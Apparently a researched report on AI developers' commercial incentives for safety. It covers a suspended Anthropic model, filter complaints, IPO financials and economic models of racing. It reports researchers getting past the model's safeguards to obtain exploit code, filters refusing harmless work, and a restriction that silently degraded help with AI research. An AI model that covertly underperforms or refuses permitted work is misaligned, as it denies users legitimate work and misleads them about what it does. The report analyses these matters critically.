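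The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the finding was minor, because less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

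The order took effect at once. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to "abruptly disable" the models, so any agent running on Fable that Friday evening would have lost its model mid-task. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

Hammond reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the suspension, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Customers lost access to the company's best model but did not leave Anthropic. The share of businesses paying the company rose 1.4 points in June to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

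That is encouraging for a developer that fears losing customers over a pause, but the circumstances were favourable. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Customers also knew the government had ordered the suspension. They might have been less forgiving if Anthropic had chosen to withdraw a model they had used for a year.

### When filters block legitimate work

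Fable's other restrictions affected particular professions. Anthropic had knowingly set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026). Another user reported that Fable would not help edit a security specialist's résumé. An immunologist said it treated the word "cancer" as a biological risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello'*.

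Anthropic reduced what it and its customers lost from a refusal by passing blocked requests to a weaker Opus model. The customer still got an answer, and Anthropic charged for it at the Opus rate. An agent could therefore finish a long task with a less capable model than the one that began it.

In August Anthropic retrained its biology filter and said that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that the company had expected the original filter to frustrate biologists, but released the model with it because waiting for a better one would have taken weeks or months. The narrower filter was therefore probably part of Anthropic's plan as well as a response to customers.

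Anthropic retreated faster over a restriction on AI research. At launch, the restriction could make Fable less effective at helping develop frontier language models without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers, developers and policy experts objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Critics objected largely to the secrecy, and some may also have suspected Anthropic of hindering its competitors.

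No published figures show how many security firms or laboratories moved their work elsewhere because of the filters. The complaints show that the restrictions were a nuisance, but they are poor evidence of lost revenue, because a researcher can post about a refusal and still keep the subscription.

### When caution attracts customers

The most prominent case of a customer leaving over a safety restriction came in early 2026, when the US government broke with Anthropic because the company refused to lift its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but its critics thought the agreement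 left a lot of room for military use.

Consumers responded very differently. Within days Claude topped Apple's App Store download charts. Some people presumably admired Anthropic's refusal, while others may have just heard of Claude for the first time or wanted to protest against the Trump administration. Downloading a free app also takes little commitment. The people who did so evidently either didn't know or didn't mind that Anthropic had loosened its own safety policy the week before the Axios report.

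Businesses were signing up quickly too. The share paying Anthropic rose from 19.5% in January (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026) to about 30.6% in March, a gain of more than five points a month, compared with 2.8 points in January. Ramp doesn't record why a company signs up, so the dispute's share of the gain is unknown. The timing fits the idea that the dispute won business customers, but Claude's coding agent was already attracting them, and Kharazian also credits Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general office agent.

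Regulated industries are a better test of whether trust brings in money, because banks and hospitals cannot buy a product that breaks the rules they must follow. Anthropic designed its new storage system partly with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. One customer it quoted said the safeguards would let the firm use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. That would bring Anthropic new revenue from a safety feature, though Anthropic selected the testimonials.

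These customers praised the control they had over their own data. They accepted monitoring for cyberattacks and biological weapons as part of the arrangement, and Anthropic says most of them understood its value. But the company did not charge for the system, so their acceptance does not show what they would pay to protect other people.

### Cheaper models and guarded secrets

Some companies run open-weight models on their own computers so that they don't have to hand data to a developer. Semafor describes executives who worry that developers will learn their business and then compete with them. Will Wilson, who runs the software company Antithesis, said that companies have to send AI developers their intellectual property "to stay in the race". He added that he himself was not afraid of Anthropic and loved Fable. OpenAI and Anthropic say they won't use customers' data to learn their business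 and compete with them.

Price has a similar effect. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, the share of tokens going to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek doubled in six months. DeepSeek's models are cheap, so its share of spending must have been smaller than its share of tokens.

Businesses that adopt open-weight models have so far mostly added them to the models they already use. Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models from payments to platforms that host many models, including open-weight ones. The share of businesses paying for AI that used such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.4% in August. The share using open-weight models is probably lower, because the platforms also offer closed models. In June, 93.2% of the platforms' users also paid Anthropic, and 85.8% paid OpenAI. The platforms' users spent a median of $248 per employee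 on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical business that paid for AI.

These sophisticated buyers could move more of their work to open-weight models if OpenAI or Anthropic became too expensive or too restrictive. That would reduce safety, because when a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer can't monitor it for misuse or withdraw it after discovering a danger. A safeguard that drives customers to open-weight models may therefore leave outsiders less protected than a weaker safeguard that customers tolerate. There is little sign of this happening on a large scale yet, and Ramp's figures don't show whether companies switched for privacy or for a lower bill.

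### How much capability companies need

An opinion article in The National favours slowing frontier development and argues that businesses should hardly mind waiting longer for the next model if most of them have more capability than they can use. It cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but fewer than 10% used agents in almost any given part. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. On this view, companies need time to connect models to their data and reorganise their work more than they need better models.

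These figures are old for a fast-moving market, but recent purchases support part of the argument. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), some businesses described making cheaper models the default for all their staff. The share of tokens going to frontier models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by September. Miles Clements, whose firm Accel has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, told Hammond that most people "don't need to operate at the frontier".

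Developers, however, earn most of their business revenue from the 1% of customers who spend the most. In October 2026, frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending, according to Kharazian, who counts Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's newer Astra as frontier models. Spending per employee among the heaviest spenders fell by 9.7% in August, perhaps because of holidays and price cuts, but reached a new high in October. A long safety test might cost a developer a great deal if its largest customers moved their coding work to a rival in the meantime, even if the typical company was untroubled by it.

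Fable's weak sales suggest that even those customers will pass up the most capable model when a cheaper one is nearly as good, so a developer that falls slightly behind could keep many of them by cutting its prices. Demand may also spread to less exacting work. Customer service and support teams' share of the spending Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects these teams to favour fast, inexpensive models. A developer that earns more of its revenue from such work should lose less by holding back a frontier model for further testing.

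## What company filings show about incentives

How much a long safety test costs a developer depends on its finances, and Anthropic was the first independent frontier developer to publish its finances in detail. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters and other outlets saw a later draft in September. Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26 and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. Some press figures conflict because they come from different versions.

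### Revenue that customers can withdraw

The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the latest quarterly figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figures for 2026 are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
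|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | Loss of $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for notes that investors could exchange for shares, which rose in value as the company did. The operating results are a better guide to whether the business covers its costs.

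Anthropic told investors that it expected most of its revenue to keep coming from metered use. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Many of them have no long contracts, so they can freely reduce their spending.

Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Revenue was less concentrated in the first nine months of 2026, when no customer supplied more than 10%. But the five largest customers together still supplied about a quarter, an average of $1.7 billion each, so losing one would hurt the business.

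### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will use. Press estimates of what it has agreed to pay range from about $417 billion to nearly $900 billion, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | Yeni Şafak, from the October prospectus | Firm payments for chips and servers agreed since late 2025 |
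| About $450 billion | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, from a draft | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, mostly impossible to cancel |
| $518 billion | Los Angeles Times, from the September draft | Planned spending on data centres and chips |
| Up to $807 billion | The New York Times, cited by The Indian Express, from the October prospectus | Computing power, chips and data centres, including conditional agreements |
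| $895.4 billion | Rijo, from the November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing |

The lower figures leave out many payments that Anthropic might still avoid. Yeni Şafak noted that including cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double its total, bringing it close to The New York Times's. Some of those contracts depend on how much capacity a supplier delivers. Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon "at least" $110 billion and SpaceXAI "up to" $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), so adding the two would combine a minimum with a maximum.

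The amendment supplied Anthropic's own total, $895.4 billion, which the October version had left blank. In the week between the two versions, the stated commitment to Google rose by $6.8 billion. The rest of the gap between The New York Times's tally and Anthropic's total probably reflects other new deals and the inclusion of more leases. Anthropic's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

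The immediate burden is smaller than these totals suggest. The commitments run until 2045 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026), and $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion over a year, and it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

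### Why delay is expensive

Many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on use. It warned investors that slower growth than expected could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default, NDTV Profit reported. Anthropic wrote in the September draft that new models drive customers' usage, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If the company holds back a finished model for more testing, it still pays for the chips but does not receive the extra revenue the model would bring.

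A rough calculation gives an idea of the amounts. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion over 92 days comes to about $1.29 billion a week. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. A six-week delay would then defer about $1.55 billion:

$1.29 billion × 20% × 6 weeks = $1.55 billion

Serving the extra customers would also have cost money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar after paying for marketing, partners' fees and running its models for customers. At that rate, the delay would have deferred about $1 billion that could have paid for research and other costs.

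Whether Anthropic eventually gets the money depends on its rivals. If every developer waits six weeks, the new model can still be a leading product for as long as planned, and the revenue arrives later. But if rivals keep to their schedules and overtake the model 26 weeks after its planned release, Anthropic gets 20 weeks of extra sales instead of 26 and loses the $1.55 billion for good. It could also lose existing business to a rival's new model during the delay. Losing 5% of its current revenue for those six weeks would cost it another $390 million.

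A developer therefore loses much less by delaying when its competitors delay too. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

Anthropic's third-quarter results are a rough check on how closely revenue follows model quality, because thezvi thinks its models compared poorly with OpenAI's that quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Growth that fast would probably have slowed anyway. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in three months, so customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers when its models were less impressive.

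The calculation also assumes that Anthropic has enough chips to serve the extra demand. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic told investors customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. If its chips are already fully used, a new model can raise revenue only by earning more per chip, for instance by doing the same work with less computing power.

Pausing training could cost less at first than delaying a release. Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared resource, and Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic paused a training run, it could use some of the chips to serve waiting customers. This would bring in revenue during the pause, but later models would be delayed.

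Anthropic could afford a delay on this scale. The $1.55 billion in the example is about 1% of the cash and short-term investments it held in September, before it received approximately $79.4 billion from selling shares to the public. The company has delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Its managers have a strong financial reason to hurry, but no financial need to release a model they believe is unsafe.

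### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic acknowledged in the September draft that safety competes with computing power and talent for funds, called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear, Hindustan Times reported. The draft reportedly gave no safety budget, though Anthropic had separately disclosed safety's 6% share of research computing for one week. The company also does not disclose how it decides to split its computing power between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

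Anthropic was more direct about competition in its October prospectus, warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, Yeni Şafak reported. This is the race-to-the-bottom argument, although Anthropic warned only of a disadvantage and did not admit to having cut any safety measures.

Anthropic also gave investors commercial reasons to care about safety. It warned that a safety failure could damage its brand and finances, and said in the draft that it believed the market would reward trustworthy and safe AI, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Dagens PS reported no estimate of the size of that reward.

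Another developer's accident could hurt Anthropic. The company told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. This risk gives Anthropic a reason to want strict rules for everyone. It also weakens the commercial case for being more careful than its rivals, because Anthropic would pay for the extra care and could still suffer from someone else's mistake.

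Anthropic argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. If so, safety and growth barely conflict. The argument has some merit, since researchers can study some dangerous behaviour only in models capable of it. But it also supports what investors would want Anthropic to do anyway, and more powerful models may behave in more dangerous ways. Anthropic acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported.

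In the November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that its models might "imminently" speed up AI progress enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy. Rijo explained that this would trigger extra safety rules. Investors therefore bought their shares knowing that the policy might soon impose new costs.

These statements call for some caution because companies write risk factors largely to limit their legal liability. A shareholder who loses money will find it harder to argue that Anthropic concealed a danger it had described at length. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Even so, Anthropic's list is unusually long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length may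 reflect sincere concern, legal caution or both.

The admission that safety competes with computing power and talent for funds is more useful evidence than the warnings of catastrophe, because it describes a choice managers already face. But a prospectus could understate a company's commitment to safety. thezvi argues that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and so played down both the danger and what it was willing to give up to reduce it.

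### Whether investors can force the pace

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). This duty gives directors a defence if shareholders complain that a safety delay cost them money. It does not require any particular amount of safety spending, and members of the public cannot sue to enforce it under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated.

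The voting rules are a stronger barrier. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors but gives it no claim on profits. The seven founders jointly control another share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The Tech Portal noted that public shareholders cannot outvote either the trust or the founders. Shareholders who want faster releases can complain or sell their shares, but they cannot replace the board.

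Critics doubt that this protects the public. A Los Angeles Times columnist objected in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that shareholders must trust the founders always to do the right thing for humanity, while Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will achieve its purpose. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Founders and employees also own shares, so they profit from growth. However, employees' extra votes on special matters depend mainly on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which should weaken that motive somewhat.

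The voting rules also do not protect Anthropic from its customers and suppliers. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). They receive non-voting shares, but Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own AI products in pricing or access to computing capacity.

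Investors have already reacted badly to the prospect of slower development. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value over two days in September after Amodei called for a slower pace. Hindustan Times reported that shares recovered partly because he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that their companies would not cut investment.

Before the listing, Axios suggested that Anthropic's public benefit duty might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. There was little sign of this in November, when Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Buyers may have accepted that the duty's restrictions could reduce their returns, or assumed that this would rarely happen.

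People disagree about what Anthropic's past decisions show. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin points to the company's enormous computing deals and its retreat from promises to slow down on its own. Amodei answers with decisions that cost the company business, including aggressive biology filters, the delay of its model Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of these decisions.

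On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that new systems were safe, and said the company's improved finances strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times. The money makes that promise easier to keep, though the founders now also have to consider a public share price.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI, went public in June 2026. It devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus to risks, or 14%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's October filing. This comparison is weak evidence of which company takes safety more seriously, because SpaceX also has to describe a rocket and satellite business.

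The more important difference is that SpaceX has other products to support it if a model is late, while Anthropic earns substantially all its revenue from AI. SpaceX should therefore find a delay easier to bear, although it could equally use the income from those products to pay for a race. SpaceX also profits from Anthropic's growth. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available.

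OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June too, but has not published a prospectus. Altman cited safety concerns when he ruled out a listing in 2026, while Yeni Şafak reported that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. OpenAI's structure is more complicated than Anthropic's single corporation (PitchBook, 2026). In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors. On paper, both companies can therefore put their mission ahead of profit.

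OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, but it still depends on investors. PYMNTS put its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, about 19 times Anthropic's. A company losing money at that rate has to keep raising more, and private investors can demand faster growth in return.

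## Economic models of developers racing each other

A developer that delays a product to test it loses much less if its rivals delay too. Economists use mathematical models of this dependence to work out when competing developers would choose less safety than they would if they decided together. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. The models below leave out customers who would pay extra for a safer product, so they isolate the pressure from rivals.

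### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that many later papers build on. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

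A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level s times the enmity e. But the team might have won anyway, with a probability of 1/n if there are n teams, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

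s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Four teams each choose 0.25, and the risk is 75%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster. Cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before, so it cuts more. Halving e to 0.5 would lower the risk to zero for two teams and to 50% for four.

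Knowing rivals' capability can increase the risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how safe it can be, so it takes more risk when the second team is close. With μ and e at 1, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 80% for four. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when the teams knew nothing about anyone's capability.

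Neither result holds in every case. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks. If capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely and so lowers the risk. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals who learn they are far apart in capability will compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners, so the overall effect of this knowledge on risk can go either way.

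Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared technology, or reducing the number of teams through mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts their model to firms that share exceptionally large profits, which leaves the losers of the race better off.

### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing more in speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while investing more in safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

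If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed because it has more rivals to outpace. The industry then moves faster and less safely.

Beyond a certain number of firms, AGI becomes so dangerous that reaching it has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing. An invented example shows why. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of going well, in which case the winner gains $100 billion, and a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion:

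60% × $100 billion − 40% × $200 billion = −$20 billion

All the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets an equally careless rival win can expect to lose $80 billion, because it would suffer the same catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

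A worse catastrophe would not change this decision. If it cost every firm $1 trillion, the winner could expect to lose $340 billion and the others $400 billion, so winning would still be worth $60 billion more than losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about the timing of deployment, because the shared loss cancels out of each player's calculation. This holds only if the risk is the same whoever wins. If a firm could lower the risk by slowing down, a worse catastrophe would give it more reason to do so.

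Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. If there are few, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk, but if there are too many, the risk rises. Restricting chips could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. There are only a handful of frontier developers, but nobody has estimated how many it would take for extra resources to raise the risk instead of lowering it.

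The researchers favour having few competitors while supporting their safety work, and they see value in a cautious public project. They also expect that if one firm convincingly commits to a slower pace, its rivals will slow down too. This gives developers a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since industry-wide rules reduce the pressure on each of them to keep up.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

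In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms release a product rather than how they divide their budgets. Two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. A firm can release it in the first period, learn from experience whether it is safe, and withdraw it if not. Or it can spend that period on beta tests before the public release, though these may miss a danger. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period if it has no competitor, and an unsafe one causes a catastrophe for which its maker is partly liable.

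The first firm to release a product earns extra profit, called a first-mover advantage. If the product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when the other firm arrives.

Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and liability for a catastrophe would be five times the profit for one period. Releasing without tests then has an expected first-period payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2. If the tests are perfect, the firms would earn more together by waiting. The temptation to release early comes from the market share that a firm gains when both products turn out to be safe:

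gain from going first = chance that both are safe × (first firm's market share − 50%)

With a 72% chance that both are safe and equal weight on the two periods, the outcome depends on the first firm's share:

- At 60%, the gain is 0.07 and both firms wait.
- At 70%, the gain is 0.14 and each firm does what it expects the other to do. If both release early, they split the market and therefore the expected loss, so each risks only 0.1.
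- At 80%, the gain is 0.22, which exceeds the whole expected loss of 0.2. Both release early, even though both would earn more by waiting.

The third case is a race to the bottom. Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases in the second case to fear of missing out, meaning a firm may release early only because it expects its rival to. They found that a race becomes more likely as the firms' technology becomes more similar, because similar products are more likely to both be safe, in which case they compete for the same customers.

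But similarity also lets a firm learn from its rival's mistakes. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 25%, and beta tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products. Liability is still five times profit and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. According to the paper's formulas, a firm that releases alone can expect to lose 0.05, while its rival can expect to earn 0.30 by watching and entering only if nothing goes wrong. If both wait, each can expect about 0.10. So neither goes first, although an early release would raise their combined expected profit from about 0.20 to 0.25.

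This free-riding on a rival's release costs the firms money, but it may benefit the public. Choi and colleagues found that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is usually best for the public if neither firm releases early.

They also derive a rule for liability:

liability = harm to society / (1 + benefit to consumers)

If consumers gain twice the firm's profit, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should bear a third of the harm. Dividing the harm this way aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm can still gain by releasing before its rival. The researchers therefore suggest weakening the advantage of releasing first or, since governments have few ways to do that, regulating releases directly according to their risk.

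Cautious customers may not always make developers more careful. Choi and colleagues note that the first firm's larger market share could also reflect customers' preference for a product that has proved safe in use. That preference would reward the firm that took the risk of releasing first.

### Two developers and four

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the race comes from each source of pressure. The model covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research, with 5% going to safety and the rest to customers. Faster research improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time to learn about safety before the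 most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them.

In Gan's model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the risk by enough. He calls the required reduction the hurdle:

hurdle = r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The first part is discounting, since money is worth more when it comes sooner. Gan sets the discount rate r at 0.25% a month. The second is the shared hazard, because with N developers, each counts only a fraction of the risk that its own speed adds. The third is the contest for the prize, which depends on how much a head start improves a developer's odds (κ) and on the prize's share of the industry's total value (π).

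Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize's share of total value is 60% with two developers and 43% with four, because each additional developer brings some value of its own. The results are:

| | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| Contest | 4.5% | 9.6% |
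| Hurdle, per month of delay | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Computing power used for capability research | 11% | 95% |
| Length of the period | 27.7 months | 14.6 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 81% |

Two developers keep speeding up until a one-month delay would reduce the risk by 5%, which happens when they devote 11% of their computing power to research. With four developers, a one-month delay never reduces the risk by the required 10.6%, so they put all their computing power into research except the 5% for safety. A rule that set the same research share for every developer would remove the second and third parts of the hurdle. Developers trying to maximise their joint payoff would then choose a share of 0.06%, which would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

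These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan starts from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies racing at full speed take 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. He then chooses κ so that three developers in his model devote an assumed 50% of their computing power to research. He therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other two forces do not account for.

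Even then, the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. If that risk is below about 12%, discounting and the shared hazard alone would push developers past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, although he argues that the risk in such a rapid takeoff should be higher than general estimates.

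The jump from two developers to four also depends on the assumption that the industry's total risk at a given research share is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of risk, adding developers can make each of them slow down, although total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five developers.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Because the accord doesn't limit speed, the hurdle stays the same and the race continues. The audits could still lower the risk if they led developers to devote more computing power to safety. With three developers, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though they would respond by doing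 more capability research. A common rule with the same safety share would cut it to 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

A developer that slowed down alone would also reduce the risk. If one of three almost stopped its research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan found that when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough, but otherwise speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are therefore more optimistic about voluntary commitments than Gan's model justifies.

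Gan's other remedy is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. In the model, this slows research as much as a common rule does. Releasing an open-weight model is a much weaker step, because its developer can keep the research behind it private. Publication would help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI, two effects Gan leaves out.

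### When rivals can hold back together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, up to a top speed of 1, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's.

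The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. Either could do better by racing, whatever its rival did.
- Between that level and (1 − g) × α, both racing and pacing are possible. Pacing means advancing no faster than the safety threshold once they reach it.
- Above (1 − g) × α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

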